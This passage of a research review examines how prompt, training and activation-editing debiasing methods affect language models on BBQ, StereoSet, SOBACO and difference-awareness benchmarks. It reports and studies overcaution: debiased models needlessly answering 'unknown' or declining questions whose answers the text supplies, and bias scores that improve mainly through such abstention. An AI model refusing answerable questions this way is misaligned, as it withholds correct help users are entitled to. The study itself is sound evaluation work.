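Hida and colleagues tested both claims about ordinary prompts with the ten formats they ran on 26 models. For each model, they calculated the Pearson correlation between its ten scores on one measure and its ten scores on another. The correlation is negative if one measure tends to fall as the other rises. The table gives the average correlations across models when the prompt included four solved examples.

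| Category | Ambiguous accuracy with disambiguated accuracy | Ambiguous accuracy with ambiguous bias | Disambiguated accuracy with disambiguated bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gender | −0.69 | −0.35 | 0.09 |
| Race | −0.67 | −0.30 | 0.02 |
| Religion | −0.72 | −0.37 | 0.07 |
| Disability | −0.76 | −0.51 | −0.04 |

In ambiguous contexts, the more accurate formats tended to show less bias, partly because a model that answers "unknown" more often gives fewer answers that could follow a stereotype. In disambiguated contexts, the average correlation between accuracy and bias was close to zero. Individual models could still have strong correlations, since positive and negative correlations across models would cancel out in the average. These results don't support the claim that accurate prompts are more biased.

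The trade-off between accuracy in ambiguous and disambiguated contexts is much clearer, with correlations of about −0.7 in every category. This fits the earlier explanation that wording changes how readily a model answers "unknown". The correlation does not measure how much accuracy a model loses in one context for each point it gains in the other. A format could gain 20 points in ambiguous contexts and lose two in disambiguated ones, or the reverse.

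The study's 2024 preprint, by Hida and colleagues, reported "tradeoffs between performance and social bias" and found that bias increased with accuracy in disambiguated contexts. It covered 12 models, nine formats and only gender. The published version, which covers more than twice as many models and four categories, reports only weak correlations.

The change in method probably matters more than the number of models. The preprint calculated a single correlation across all models and formats, so differences between models could produce a correlation that no single model shows. Its four OPT models answered about a third of the disambiguated questions correctly, as random guessing would, and their average bias scores were within about half a point of zero. The four Llama 2 models answered 42% to 55% correctly and had bias scores of 3.8 to 12.4. Correlating only the 12 models' average scores,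 which removes the differences between formats, gives about 0.66. Weak models that are neither accurate nor biased could therefore produce the pattern, even if changing the prompt has no such effect on any one model.

### Three debiasing prompts on both halves of BBQ

Yang and colleagues tested whether debiasing lowers accuracy. They ran BBQ on two open-weight models, Llama2-7B-Chat and Mistral-7B-Instruct, and on the closed GPT-3.5-Turbo, with three methods:

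- **Reprompting:** the method that Gallegos and colleagues called asking again, in which the model revises its first answer.
- **Suffix:** the prompt ends with "The answer that does not contain bias about", the category and "is", and the model completes the sentence with an option letter.
- **Chain of thought:** the user asks for an unbiased answer, has the model reason about how to avoid stereotypes, and then asks for a single choice.

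The last column of the table, calculated from their results, excludes abstentions and gives the share of correct answers among those that named a person. All figures are percentages.

| Model and method | Right, ambiguous | Right, disambiguated | "Unknown", disambiguated | Right when naming a person, disambiguated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama2-7B-Chat, none | 44.88 | 43.96 | 31.21 | 64 |
| Reprompting | 34.47 | 55.07 | 16.80 | 66 |
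| Suffix | 57.73 | 33.25 | 42.35 | 58 |
| Chain of thought | 62.00 | 32.71 | 43.34 | 58 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct, none | 35.85 | 77.30 | 13.40 | 89 |
| Reprompting | 42.01 | 67.73 | 17.95 | 83 |
| Suffix | 90.04 | 17.12 | 77.08 | 75 |
| Chain of thought | 85.27 | 37.12 | 54.32 | 81 |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo, none | 78.62 | 89.13 | 7.08 | 96 |
| Reprompting | 87.44 | 64.70 | 30.94 | 94 |
| Suffix | 93.24 | 52.65 | 44.49 | 95 |
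| Chain of thought | 97.96 | 71.45 | 26.83 | 98 |

In all nine combinations of model and method, accuracy in ambiguous contexts and accuracy in disambiguated contexts moved in opposite directions. In eight of them, disambiguated accuracy fell and ambiguous accuracy rose. The exception was reprompting Llama 2, which made the model abstain less, so it did better in disambiguated contexts and worse in ambiguous ones.

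The suffix had the largest effect on Mistral. Of every 100 ambiguous questions, the model answered about 36 correctly without the suffix and 90 with it. Of every 100 disambiguated questions, whose answers are in the text, it answered 77 correctly without the suffix and only 17 with it, because it now chose "unknown" 77 times. Accuracy on ambiguous questions alone doesn't reflect this loss, and averaging the two accuracies obscures it, since the average fell only from 56.6% to 53.6%.

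Besides abstaining too often, Mistral also answered less accurately with the suffix. When it named a person in a disambiguated context, it was right 89% of the time without the suffix and 75% with it. If it had started abstaining on the hardest questions, this figure should have risen. GPT-3.5's figure hardly changed under any method, so its accuracy losses came almost entirely from abstaining.

Reprompting did well when Gallegos and colleagues tested it on GPT-3.5 Turbo, but they used only ambiguous questions. Yang and colleagues found a similar gain on ambiguous questions, from 78.6% to 87.4%, but also a loss of 24 points on disambiguated questions.

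### Why the bias score improves

BBQ's ambiguous bias score multiplies the error rate by the model's lean towards stereotypes, so it shrinks when the model abstains more, even if the lean stays the same. With the suffix, Mistral's score fell from 3.00 to 0.15 on a scale from −100 to 100. Its error rate in ambiguous contexts fell from 64.15% to 9.96%, and the lean that the formula takes from the disambiguated answers fell from 4.69 to 3.10. If the lean had stayed at 4.69, the score would still have fallen to

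> 0.0996 × 4.69 = 0.47

More abstention alone therefore accounts for about nine tenths of the improvement.

The answers to ambiguous questions suggest the same. When Mistral guessed a person, its guess followed the stereotype 60% of the time without the suffix and 56% with it. GPT-3.5 guessed much less often with the suffix or chain of thought, but the share of its guesses that followed the stereotype rose from 60% to 68% with the suffix and to 64% with chain of thought. Its bias score still improved, from 0.46 to 0.27 with the suffix and to 0.03 with chain of thought.

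Li, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Bias Scores*, separate the two effects by calculating the lean from the ambiguous answers alone. They added an instruction to abstain to BBQ's age questions to measure its effect by itself. In Qwen2.5-7B, "unknown" answers rose from 2.1% to 23.4%, and stereotyped answers fell from 52.1% to 32.4%. By their method, abstention accounts for about 57% of that fall, and a weaker preference for the stereotype accounts for the rest. In Mistral-7B, abstention accounts for about 82% of the fall.

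They found a similar problem with activation editing. One edit to Qwen2.5-7B lowered the ambiguous score in all 11 BBQ categories, but it lowered the disambiguated score, which excludes abstentions, in only eight. In a check of six categories, the edit changed 23.1% of ambiguous answers and 20.8% of disambiguated ones to "unknown", so abstentions rose almost as much where "unknown" was the wrong answer as where it was right. The problem is not universal. In Llama-3.2-3B, the ambiguous score did not change, while the disambiguated score fell in all six categories tested. Across 99 combinations of settings, abstention accounted for a median of 4% of the change, and for more than half of it in only 17% of combinations.

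Some studies of debiasing could not detect over-abstention because they used only ambiguous questions. *DeFrame* (2026) did so and also counted refusals as "unknown", so a model that refused every question would get a perfect score. *Collective Bias Mitigation via Model Routing and Collaboration* (2026) left out the disambiguated questions to measure a model's inherent bias separately from its reasoning. This is reasonable for measuring bias, but it is poorly suited to judging a debiasing method that may just make the model stop answering.

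The wording of the "unknown" option also affects how often models choose it. In a pilot for *BanglaBBQ* (2026), a version of BBQ for Bangladesh, models almost never chose a literal Bangla translation of "unknown". The final version uses "not enough information" instead. A rise in abstention may therefore be larger or smaller on one version of BBQ than on another.

### Removing the "unknown" option

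Yang and colleagues then removed "unknown" from the options, leaving the model with two people to choose from. In disambiguated contexts, Mistral's accuracy was 87.8% without debiasing, 78.0% with reprompting and about 66% with each of the other two methods. It refused to choose in fewer than 4% of cases, so abstention explains little of this loss. With the suffix, it named the wrong person 30% of the time, up from 12%.

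In ambiguous contexts, the suffix almost removed Mistral's lean toward stereotyped answers, which fell from 57.3% to 47.0% while anti-stereotyped answers rose from 41.6% to 45.6%. Together with the lower accuracy, this suggests that the suffix made the model's choices more random. The bias score in disambiguated contexts was only −0.63 on a scale from −100 to 100. It would have been strongly negative if the model had overcorrected by naming the anti-stereotyped person even when the facts pointed to the other.

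GPT-3.5 kept abstaining even without an option to do so, declining to choose in 80% of ambiguous questions without debiasing and 98% with chain of thought. Yang and colleagues contrast this with the open models' results and conclude that the open models relied heavily on evasive answers. That conclusion is somewhat unfair, because the test had removed the correct answer, and a model that picks one of the remaining options is following its instructions. The results on disambiguated questions are better evidence because the correct answer was still among the options.

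The team also ran a smaller check on six newer open-weight models from the Llama 3, Mistral Small and Qwen2.5 families. They turned the sentence pairs of CrowS-Pairs into questions and added an instruction to treat groups equally and choose "unknown" when information is missing. In Qwen2.5-32B, the instruction cut stereotyped choices from 36.0% to 5.6% when "unknown" was an option, but only from 61.6% to 54.4% when it wasn't. Most of the improvement therefore depended on the model being able to abstain. CrowS-Pairs has no disambiguated contexts, so it can't show whether the newer models would also abstain when they should answer.

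### The cost on StereoSet

Yang and colleagues also tested the two open-weight models on both StereoSet tasks, filling in a blank and choosing the next sentence. The language modeling score, which measures how well a model picks out meaningful continuations, fell in all 12 combinations of model, task and debiasing method, and the combined score fell in 10.

The suffix again had the largest effects on Mistral. In the fill-in task, it moved the stereotype score from 62.02 to exactly 50, the ideal, but lowered the language modeling score from 68.36 to 54.03. In the next-sentence task, the model was already balanced at 50.22, and the suffix moved it to 33.98, well towards the anti-stereotyped side, which shows that a debiasing method can bias a balanced model. The language modeling score in that task fell from 73.25 to 46.83, about what random choice would give.

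When Mistral had to pick one of three continuations in the next-sentence task, the suffix raised the share of unrelated picks from 11% to 29%. In one item, the context describes an Arab man and the unrelated continuation is "My dog wants a walk." Picking it avoids saying anything about the man, so it may be another way to abstain. Li and colleagues found that their activation edits barely changed StereoSet's language modeling score, and they argue from this that models over-abstain only when abstaining is a legitimate answer, such as "cannot be determined". Mistral's results suggest that this limit may not apply to debiasing prompts, which tell the model directly to avoid bias.

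### Whether the models recognize bias

A model told to avoid bias has to detect when an answer would be biased. Yang and colleagues tested this by showing each model a BBQ passage with an answer and asking whether they contained bias. The expected response was yes for ambiguous passages, where the answer followed a stereotype without evidence, and no for disambiguated passages, where the answer was correct and supported by the text.

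When asked whether an answer was biased, the models mostly said yes for both stereotyped and correct answers. On questions about physical appearance, Llama 2 reported bias in 99% of the stereotyped answers and 97% of the correct ones. The figures were 90% and 86% for Mistral, and 89% and 79% for GPT-3.5. Four rewordings of the question gave broadly similar results, though one lowered GPT-3.5's figure for correct answers to 60%. The models may have been reacting to any mention of a sensitive topic, or they may tend to answer yes.

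In *DeCAP*, Bae, Choi and Lee (2025) found a related weakness when they asked models to judge whether a BBQ question was ambiguous. Llama 3 correctly identified 94.4% of the ambiguous questions but only 34.2% of the disambiguated ones. GPT-3.5 identified 90.9% and 64.0%.

These failures would explain over-abstention. A model that classifies a correct answer as biased, or a clear passage as lacking information, will choose "unknown" when told to be fair. Consistent with this explanation, GPT-3.5 did better than Mistral on both tests and lost less accuracy with the suffix and chain of thought, although it lost more with reprompting. None of these studies checked whether the models abstained on the same questions they had misjudged, which would be a much stronger test.

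### When more abstention is worth the cost

Abstaining too often may still be the better policy if wrong answers do serious harm. With the suffix, Mistral's wrong answers in disambiguated contexts fell from 9.3% to 5.8%, while its needless abstentions rose from 13.4% to 77.1%. That is about 18 extra abstentions for each error avoided, so a wrong answer would have to be at least roughly 18 times as harmful as a needless "unknown" to justify the trade-off.

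The trade-off improves when more questions are ambiguous, because the suffix also stopped Mistral from guessing wrong on 54 of every 100 ambiguous questions. If half the questions are ambiguous, as in BBQ, the suffix causes about 1.1 needless abstentions for each error it prevents. If one in ten is ambiguous, it causes about 6.7. The same prompt could therefore suit a tool that often gets incomplete information but make one that works from complete records much less useful. A plain average of the two accuracies gives ambiguous and unambiguous questions equal weight. This matches the split BBQ's designers chose, which may be far from the proportion in real use.

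### Matching the instruction to the context

The losses also depend on the prompt. Xu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Social Bias in Large Language Models*, compared five existing anti-bias prompts on Llama-3-8B-Instruct. The model answered 86.3% of the disambiguated questions correctly without an anti-bias prompt, and 83.9%, 79.4%, 63.7%, 39.8% and 4.2% with the five prompts. The prompts that gave 79.4% and 4.2% came from the same earlier study. Accuracy was generally lower with prompts that left less bias, but in GPT-3.5 one prompt reduced the bias score slightly, from 0.094 to 0.074, and raised accuracy from 84.0% to 88.0%.

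*DeCAP* gives the model different instructions for ambiguous and disambiguated contexts to try to avoid the loss in accuracy. Bae and colleagues first measured this loss with a fixed instruction to choose "unknown" when information is insufficient. In Llama-3-8B-Instruct, the fixed instruction raised accuracy in ambiguous contexts from 31.7% to 84.6% but lowered it in disambiguated contexts from 84.6% to 57.2%. It also raised the bias score in disambiguated contexts from 7.02 to 10.38.

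Their method has the model answer the question and explain its answer, then measures how many words the explanation shares with the passage. Little overlap suggests the model had to invent its reasons, so the method treats the question as ambiguous and tells the model to choose "unknown" rather than assume. If there is more overlap, it tells the model to choose the right answer. It also adds a neutral sentence about the topic, generated with another prompt.

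The overlap test classified about 88% of both kinds of question correctly, a much more balanced result than asking the models directly produced. In Llama-3-8B-Instruct, average accuracy across both contexts rose to 83.5%, compared with 70.9% for the fixed instruction. Even with perfect accuracy on ambiguous questions, an 83.5% average requires at least 67% accuracy on disambiguated ones, so the method lost at least 9.8 points less on disambiguated questions than the fixed instruction did.

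The method's main weakness is that it is much less accurate when it misclassifies a question. In the base version of Llama 3 8B, accuracy was 92.0% on ambiguous questions and 71.2% on disambiguated ones when the method classified them correctly, but only 18.7% and 11.0% when it didn't. The test also suits BBQ, whose disambiguated questions include added sentences that settle the answer and that an explanation can easily repeat. It may work less well on passages where the answer needs several steps of inference. Bae and colleagues also tried a second benchmark, but all its questions are ambiguous, so it can't show whether the method avoids over-abstention elsewhere.

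Xu and colleagues instead change the question before the model answers it. One call to the model substitutes symbols for the words that identify social groups, so a grandfather and grandson might become X and Y. A second call can add positive descriptions chosen to offset the stereotype, and a final call answers the altered question. Sivakumar and colleagues tried similar placeholders on WinoBias, and the placeholders helped some models much more than others.

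On BBQ, the method lowered bias scores by up to 87.7%, while accuracy on disambiguated questions fell by at most 6.8% of its original value. On StereoSet's fill-in task, the version with added descriptions moved Llama 3's stereotype score from 64.53 to 50.67, while its language modeling score fell from 94.20 to 89.43. This is a much better result than Mistral's with the suffix, although the models and test set-ups differ. The method never instructs the answering model to be fair, so it should be less likely to make the model cautious. It costs about 5.5 times as much as ordinary chain-of-thought prompting, and it can only work when the question still makes sense without the words that name social groups.

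### Whether newer models still over-abstain

Studies from 2026 still find this trade-off. *Bi-directional Bias Attribution* (2026) compared several debiasing methods on BBQ and found that debiasing prefixes and self-debiasing raised accuracy on ambiguous questions but sharply lowered it on disambiguated ones.

In *Alignment with Reflect-Reasoning*, Bell, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained models to check and revise their own drafts against whatever principles the prompt contains, though not with the aim of debiasing them. On BBQ, a base model with no principles in the prompt answered 25.7% of the ambiguous questions and 86.9% of the disambiguated ones correctly. With safety principles in the prompt, it answered 92.4% and 48.8% correctly. General instructions about safety can therefore cause the same over-abstention as instructions about stereotypes. The average of the two accuracies rose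 from 56.3% to 70.6%, so reporting only the average would have hidden the 38-point loss on disambiguated questions.

Bell and colleagues trained models with 7 to 32 billion parameters, including the recent Qwen3.8-27B. These are much smaller than the strongest current models, which may have less of a problem to begin with. *StereoTales* reports a score of 99.7% for Claude Opus on BBQ. If that figure covers both kinds of context, the model makes almost no errors in either. Such a model would have little to gain on BBQ from a debiasing prompt, but it could still lose accuracy if the prompt made it more cautious.

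## Whether debiasing also removes correct social knowledge

The passages in BBQ's disambiguated questions contain the answer, but in ordinary language people often leave part of the answer to shared social knowledge. In Japan, for example, the Shichi-go-san festival celebrates girls at the ages of three and seven and boys at five, so someone who celebrated it at three and seven is presumably female. This inference involves gender, but it isn't a stereotype. If a debiasing method stops a model from making such inferences, BBQ can't detect the loss.

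Yamamoto, Kumon and colleagues (2025), in *Bias Mitigation or Cultural Commonsense?*, looked for this cost with SOBACO, a Japanese benchmark made of paired questions. The questions in a pair differ only in one added fact:

| | Bias question | Cultural question |
|---|---|---|
| Background | Sato and Suzuki are a man and a woman in a relationship | The same |
| Added fact | Suzuki violently attacked Sato | Sato celebrated Shichi-go-san at three and seven |
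| Question | Who is female? | The same |
| Stereotyped answer | Sato | None |
| Right answer | Unknown | Sato |

A stereotype applies a generalization about a group to a person without enough evidence, whereas a correct social inference rests on a fact or custom that establishes the conclusion. Telling them apart partly requires judgment. For example, learning that a partner attacked Sato may make it more likely that Sato is a woman, but doesn't prove it. Yamamoto and colleagues asked four Japanese crowdworkers whether each conclusion was stereotypical, or plausible as cultural commonsense, and kept the templates on which at least three said yes.

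### The argument that the cost is unavoidable

The case for an unavoidable cost has two premises and a conclusion:

- **Shared associations:** Stereotyped and correct answers draw on the same learned links between social groups and other words.
- **No discrimination between cases:** Debiasing weakens these links without telling stereotypes and correct inferences apart.
- **Conclusion:** The model therefore loses correct answers along with stereotyped ones.

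The cost is unavoidable only if the premises hold for every model and every debiasing method. If the links overlap only partly, or if some method can tell some of the cases apart, there may still be a cost, but better methods could reduce it. Yamamoto and colleagues make a weaker claim. They found that current methods lose correct answers, and they call for methods that take this into account.

### Why earlier tests found little cost

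Researchers used to test whether debiasing harmed a model's abilities mainly with general language tests. In *An Empirical Survey of the Effectiveness of Debiasing Techniques*, Meade, Poole-Dayan and Reddy (2021) compared five techniques on BERT, ALBERT, RoBERTa and GPT-2, which are small by current standards. They trained the debiased models on GLUE, a collection of language-understanding tasks, and found that debiasing had little effect on their scores. Gender debiasing changed GPT-2's average score by between −0.38 and +1.20 points and lowered BERT's by at most 1.46. They suggest that training on the tasks lets a model relearn useful information that debiasing had removed.

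The models' ability to predict text suffered more. SentenceDebias, which removes an estimated gender direction from a model's internal representations, moved GPT-2's gender stereotype score on StereoSet from 62.65 to 56.05, closer to the ideal of 50 than any other technique did. But it also more than doubled the model's perplexity, a measure of how poorly it predicts text, from 30.2 to 65.5. Meade and colleagues point out that a model choosing at random would get a perfect stereotype score, so it is unclear how much of such an improvement is a real reduction in bias.

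Kaneko, Bollegala and Okazaki (2023), in *The Impact of Debiasing on the Performance of Language Models*, argued that general tests understate how much debiasing lowers performance because few test items involve the group that debiasing targets. In CoLA, a GLUE task about whether sentences are grammatical, only 174 of 1,043 items contain a female word. After BERT was trained on text that included gender-swapped copies of sentences, its CoLA score fell by 1.36 points overall but by 3.42 points on those items. Kaneko and colleagues tested three debiasing methods on nine tasks, and in all 27 combinations the change in score was worse on items with female words than on the whole test. In four of them, the model improved overall but got worse on these items.

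Many of the differences are below half a point, and the study covers only one old model, but their consistent direction is still good evidence that an overall score can hide a loss of accuracy. Gender swapping can also teach the model something false, as when it turns "She gets pregnant" into "He gets pregnant". However, a sentence with a female word doesn't necessarily test knowledge about women. SOBACO is a more direct test because its cultural questions require social knowledge.

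### What the SOBACO experiment found

SOBACO has 66 templates for bias questions and 66 for cultural ones, covering age, gender and rank. In one cultural question about rank, Suzuki bows deeply when Sato enters a meeting room, and the model has to say who is senior. Varying the names, some words and the order of the options produces 11,952 questions, half on bias and half on culture. The questions therefore cover fairly few topics for their number.

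Yamamoto and colleagues tested ten models. Nine are open-weight: four Llama 3.1 models, four Swallow models (versions of Llama with further training on Japanese) and DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B, which reasons in writing before it answers. For comparison, they also used JCommonsenseQA, a Japanese test of general common sense that asks, for example, which city is the capital of the United States. The table gives the results without debiasing. The bias score is the difference score used for BBQ, where zero is ideal.

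| Model | Bias score | Cultural accuracy | General accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swallow-8B | 0.099 | 0.402 | 0.842 |
| Swallow-8B-Instruct | 0.109 | 0.383 | 0.897 |
| Swallow-70B | 0.175 | 0.480 | 0.933 |
| Swallow-70B-Instruct | 0.297 | 0.512 | 0.937 |
| Llama-8B | 0.105 | 0.432 | 0.744 |
| Llama-8B-Instruct | 0.118 | 0.395 | 0.804 |
| Llama-70B | 0.158 | 0.373 | 0.904 |
| Llama-70B-Instruct | 0.243 | 0.526 | 0.923 |
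| GPT-4o-mini (closed) | 0.299 | 0.385 | 0.945 |
| DeepSeek-70B | 0.132 | 0.666 | 0.940 |

Random guessing among three options would give a cultural accuracy of 0.33, so several of the models had little cultural knowledge to lose.

The team then tried four debiasing prompts, each in three wordings, and averaged the results across the wordings. One prompt warned the model not to give a biased answer. Another asked for a reason in favour of each option, without mentioning bias. The other two were self-debiasing methods from Gallegos and colleagues, one using explanation and the other asking the model again.

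Prompts that lowered a model's bias score usually lowered its cultural accuracy too. The self-debiasing prompts produced the largest reductions in both. The largest relative loss of cultural accuracy was 75%. Across the 40 combinations of model and prompt, the percentage changes in bias score and cultural accuracy had a rank correlation of 0.61, so larger reductions in bias tended to come with larger losses of cultural accuracy. For general accuracy, the correlation was only 0.03.

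The correlation between bias and cultural accuracy was positive within nine of the ten models and zero in the other, so differences between models probably don't explain it, unlike in the preprint by Hida and colleagues. Each within-model correlation uses only four prompts and is weak evidence alone, but together they support the pooled result.

The prompts for reasoning or revision didn't reduce bias in the 8B models or in models without instruction tuning (training to follow instructions). Some of these models may not have understood what to avoid. When prompted to identify the stereotyped option during self-debiasing by explanation, Swallow-70B-Instruct did so 72% of the time, but Llama-70B only 17%.

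Yamamoto and colleagues also debiased Swallow-70B-Instruct by training it on 7,410 BBQ questions about disability, nationality, physical appearance and religion. SOBACO has no categories for these topics, but the model's SOBACO bias score and cultural accuracy both fell over three rounds of training. The loss of accuracy is therefore not limited to debiasing prompts. Because "unknown" is the right answer to half of BBQ's questions, the training may have taught the model to choose it more readily on any topic.

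### Withheld answers or lost knowledge

The contrast between 0.61 and 0.03 is weaker evidence than it looks that debiasing specifically harms cultural knowledge. The general test has no "unknown" option, so a more cautious model can't lose points on it by abstaining. Six of the ten models also scored above 90% on it, which suggests that most of its questions are too easy to reveal small losses. Yamamoto and colleagues acknowledge both problems.

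Abstention explains most of the loss in at least one case. When the prompt asked Llama-70B-Instruct to answer again without stereotypes, its share of "unknown" answers to cultural questions rose from 25.1% to 83.9%. "Unknown" is the right answer to only about 2% of these questions, so the model's accuracy could be at most

> (1 − 0.839) + 0.02 ≈ 0.18

Its accuracy was 0.526 before, so abstention alone guarantees a relative loss of about 65%.

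The accuracy of the remaining answers gives some idea of whether debiasing also removed knowledge. Before debiasing, Llama-70B-Instruct was right 68% to 70% of the time when it named a person. The 75% loss was probably measured with this model and prompt, since no other combination produced as many "unknown" answers to cultural questions. If so, the model was right 69% to 82% of the time when it named a person after debiasing. Debiasing apparently left much of the knowledge in place but made the model answer "unknown" instead.

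This calculation can't rule out lost knowledge, because the model may have abstained mainly on the questions it was most likely to get wrong. A better test would remove the "unknown" option. Yang and colleagues did this with BBQ and found that over-abstention was only part of Mistral's problem.

SOBACO also includes control questions that could help show why debiased models answer "unknown". In one, Sato is the same age as Suzuki's mother, so the text establishes who is older without any need for cultural knowledge. Yamamoto and colleagues used these questions to check their crowdworkers and adjust the basic prompt. If debiasing prompts also made models answer "unknown" to them, the cause would be general caution rather than damage to cultural knowledge. A user gets no answer in either case, but a better prompt could recover the answer only if the model still had the knowledge.

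### Whether facts and stereotypes share associations

*Dual Debiasing* (Limisiewicz, Mareček and Musil, 2025) compared how open-weight Llama models represent stereotypical gender, as in "salesperson", and factual gender, as in "king". In Llama 2 13B, a few internal dimensions carried a strong signal of factual gender, while the signal of stereotypical gender was weaker and spread over many more. The paper's method, 2DAMA, edits the model's weights to erase the dimensions related to stereotypes, except those that also carry a relatively strong factual signal.

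In each edited layer, 2DAMA erased hundreds of dimensions and spared 12 to 22. This removed about 99% of the statistical association with stereotypes, but also 54% to 69% of the association with factual gender. The stereotype and factual gender signals therefore overlap substantially, though not completely.

The model's behaviour shows a similar pattern. Limisiewicz and colleagues measured how strongly a word's stereotypical and factual gender ratings affected whether Llama 3 8B continued a sentence with "he" or "she":

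| Method | Effect of stereotype | Effect of factual gender |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.262 | 0.333 |
| DAMA, an earlier method | 0.069 | 0.090 |
| DAMA with a newer erasure step | 0.084 | 0.157 |
| 2DAMA | 0.140 | 0.209 |

The earlier method reduced both the stereotype effect and the factual effect by almost three quarters, as we would expect if the cost were unavoidable. 2DAMA reduced the stereotype effect by 47% and the factual effect by 37%, so it kept more of the factual effect partly because it made a weaker edit. It was more selective in Llama 2 13B, reducing them by 51% and 36%.

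Holstege, Ravfogel and Wouters (2025), in *Preserving Task-Relevant Information Under Linear Concept Removal*, proved that erasing one signal from a model can leave another intact even when the two overlap. Suppose the stereotype signal points in the direction (1, 0) and the factual signal in the direction (0.6, 0.8). Setting the first number to zero erases the stereotype signal but shortens the factual one to (0, 0.8). Their method, SPLICE, would instead replace the first number with 0.75 times the second, which turns the stereotype signal into (0, 0) and leaves the factual signal at (0.6, 0.8). This is impossible only when both signals lie along the same line. With more dimensions, it is possible as long as the two sets of directions have none in common.

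One study applied the erasure method SPLICE to the last layer of three Llama models. It measured how much a one-unit increase in the rating for stereotypical or factual gender multiplied the odds of "he" over "she", where a multiplier of 1 means no effect. In Llama 3 8B, SPLICE lowered the multiplier for stereotypes from 3.98 to 0.82, and two standard erasure methods lowered it almost as much. The multiplier for factual gender fell from 19.02 to 13.43 with SPLICE, but to 7.68 and 3.50 with the standard methods. In the two Llama 2 models, SPLICE increased the effect of factual gender.

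These results are good evidence that stereotypes can be separated from facts. But Holstege and colleagues had to specify in advance which information to keep, and SPLICE sometimes fails in a model's middle layers. Both studies also used words whose meaning includes gender, such as "waitress". Knowledge of customs, such as festivals or bowing, may be harder to isolate, and nobody could list every custom in advance.

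### Whether debiasing can tell the cases apart

Debiasing may affect correct inferences about groups as well as stereotypes. *Fairness through Difference Awareness* (Wang, Phan and colleagues, 2025) studies questions where the right answer treats groups differently. For example, the military draft in the United States applies only to men, and a synagogue may limit its search for an executive director to Reform Jews. Of the 37 earlier fairness benchmarks the paper reviews, 32 define fairness as treating groups the same, so a model could do well on them by ignoring every difference between groups.

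They built eight benchmarks of 2,000 questions each. Four test facts, such as law and employment statistics, and four test value judgments, such as which groups should benefit from affirmative action. In half of each benchmark's questions the right answer distinguishes between groups, and in the other half it treats them the same. The benchmarks use two scores:

> difference awareness = correctly distinguished cases / all cases that call for a distinction

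> contextual awareness = correctly distinguished cases / (correctly distinguished cases + cases wrongly treated as different)

Suppose a model correctly distinguishes the groups in 600 of 1,000 cases that call for it, and wrongly distinguishes them in 200 of 1,000 cases that don't. Its difference awareness is 600/1,000 = 0.60, and its contextual awareness is 600/800 = 0.75. Contextual awareness is necessary because a model could get a perfect difference awareness score by always picking the more plausible group.

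Wang and colleagues tried four debiasing prompts on three of the larger models in their study. Difference awareness fell in nearly every case, and it fell more on value judgments than on facts. One model had correctly answered that women were overrepresented in an occupation, but when told to be fair, it answered that neither men nor women were. The exception was a benchmark about which religious groups could claim asylum. Wang and colleagues suggest that a model prompted to be unbiased may tend to accept one group's claim rather than reject both. Prompts that encouraged models to differentiate between groups raised difference awareness but lowered contextual awareness. These results support the premise for simple prompts, which seem to make models more or less likely to distinguish groups in general.

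In *Do LLMs Really Lack Difference Awareness?*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) argue that models can recognize relevant differences but default to equal treatment because it is an easier rule. Their prompt has the model judge whether the situation justifies treating groups differently before it makes a decision. They tested ten models, including the recent Kimi-K2.6 and GLM-5.1, on the four benchmarks of value judgments. In 28 of the 40 combinations of model and benchmark, the two-step prompt produced the highest difference awareness of the five methods compared.

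However, models often failed to distinguish between cases in the first step. Different treatment was justified in half the cases, but Llama 3 8B labeled it justified in at least 98.9% of cases on every benchmark. A model can score well on difference awareness this way without identifying which cases justify different treatment. When Zhang and colleagues supplied the correct answer to the first step, decisions improved on two benchmarks but hardly changed on the other two. The study shows that a prompt can overcome the tendency toward equal treatment, but not that models can then identify when an exception is justified. It also leaves out factual questions, so it provides little evidence on whether debiasing removes correct knowledge.

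SOBACO offers a more direct comparison. A model that can tell stereotypes from correct inferences should answer "unknown" much more often to bias questions than to cultural ones. The table shows how often three models did so:

| Model and prompt | "Unknown", bias questions | "Unknown", cultural questions | Difference, points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-70B-Instruct, basic | 58.2% | 25.1% | 33.1 |
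| Reasons for each option | 70.3% | 29.0% | 41.3 |
| Explanation | 88.1% | 53.8% | 34.3 |
| Asking again | 94.0% | 83.9% | 10.1 |
| Swallow-70B-Instruct, basic | 49.7% | 23.6% | 26.1 |
| Reasons for each option | 56.7% | 35.8% | 20.9 |
| Explanation | 91.3% | 68.8% | 22.5 |
| Asking again | 84.3% | 67.4% | 16.9 |
| DeepSeek-70B, basic | 79.4% | 17.1% | 62.3 |
| Reasons for each option | 78.6% | 26.6% | 52.0 |
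| Explanation | 88.8% | 34.7% | 54.1 |
| Asking again | 83.3% | 22.5% | 60.8 |

Asking Llama-70B-Instruct again nearly erased the distinction. Asking it for reasons, without mentioning bias, made the distinction clearer, but the same prompt made it less clear in the other two models. The loss in task accuracy therefore depends on both the prompt and the model.

DeepSeek-70B is the clearest evidence that the trade-off between low bias and cultural accuracy is avoidable. With the basic prompt, it had the highest cultural accuracy of all ten models and the lowest bias score among the 70B models. Yamamoto and colleagues suggest that written reasoning helps when an answer requires several steps, such as working out that Suzuki must be male if Sato is female. DeepSeek did worse on questions about rank than on other questions, possibly because it often reasoned in Chinese and missed the nuances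 of Japanese honorifics.

The experiment doesn't isolate the effect of reasoning, because it included no version of the same model that answered without reasoning. Even with reasoning, self-debiasing by explanation raised DeepSeek's "unknown" answers to cultural questions, nearly all of them wrong, by about 18 points, while raising its correct "unknown" answers to bias questions by about 9.

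## Debiasing by training or editing the model: prompt dependence and cost

A debiasing prompt works only if the model interprets it as intended, and the same sentence can reduce bias in one model and increase it in another. With open weights, researchers can instead retrain the model or edit its activations while it runs. These methods could depend less on wording because they change how the model represents or uses information about social groups, regardless of the prompt. Researchers have to vary the prompt to test this, and they also have to check what the model has become worse at.

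### Affine concept editing, step by step

After finding that anti-bias instructions left large gaps in realistic hiring prompts, Karvonen and Marks used affine concept editing to change the activations of four open-weight models. A language model processes text in a series of layers, each of which computes a list of several thousand numbers, called activations, for every token (a word or part of a word). Each list can be treated as a point in a space with that many dimensions, where a concept such as race often corresponds roughly to a direction. Affine concept editing moves every point to a neutral position along that direction.

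Karvonen and Marks took their directions from short decision scenarios, about matters such as hiring and credit, that a language model had written. For race, the method starts by averaging the activations h(x) over all tokens of the texts x about each group:

> r₊ = average of h(x) for White people
>
> r₋ = average of h(x) for Black people

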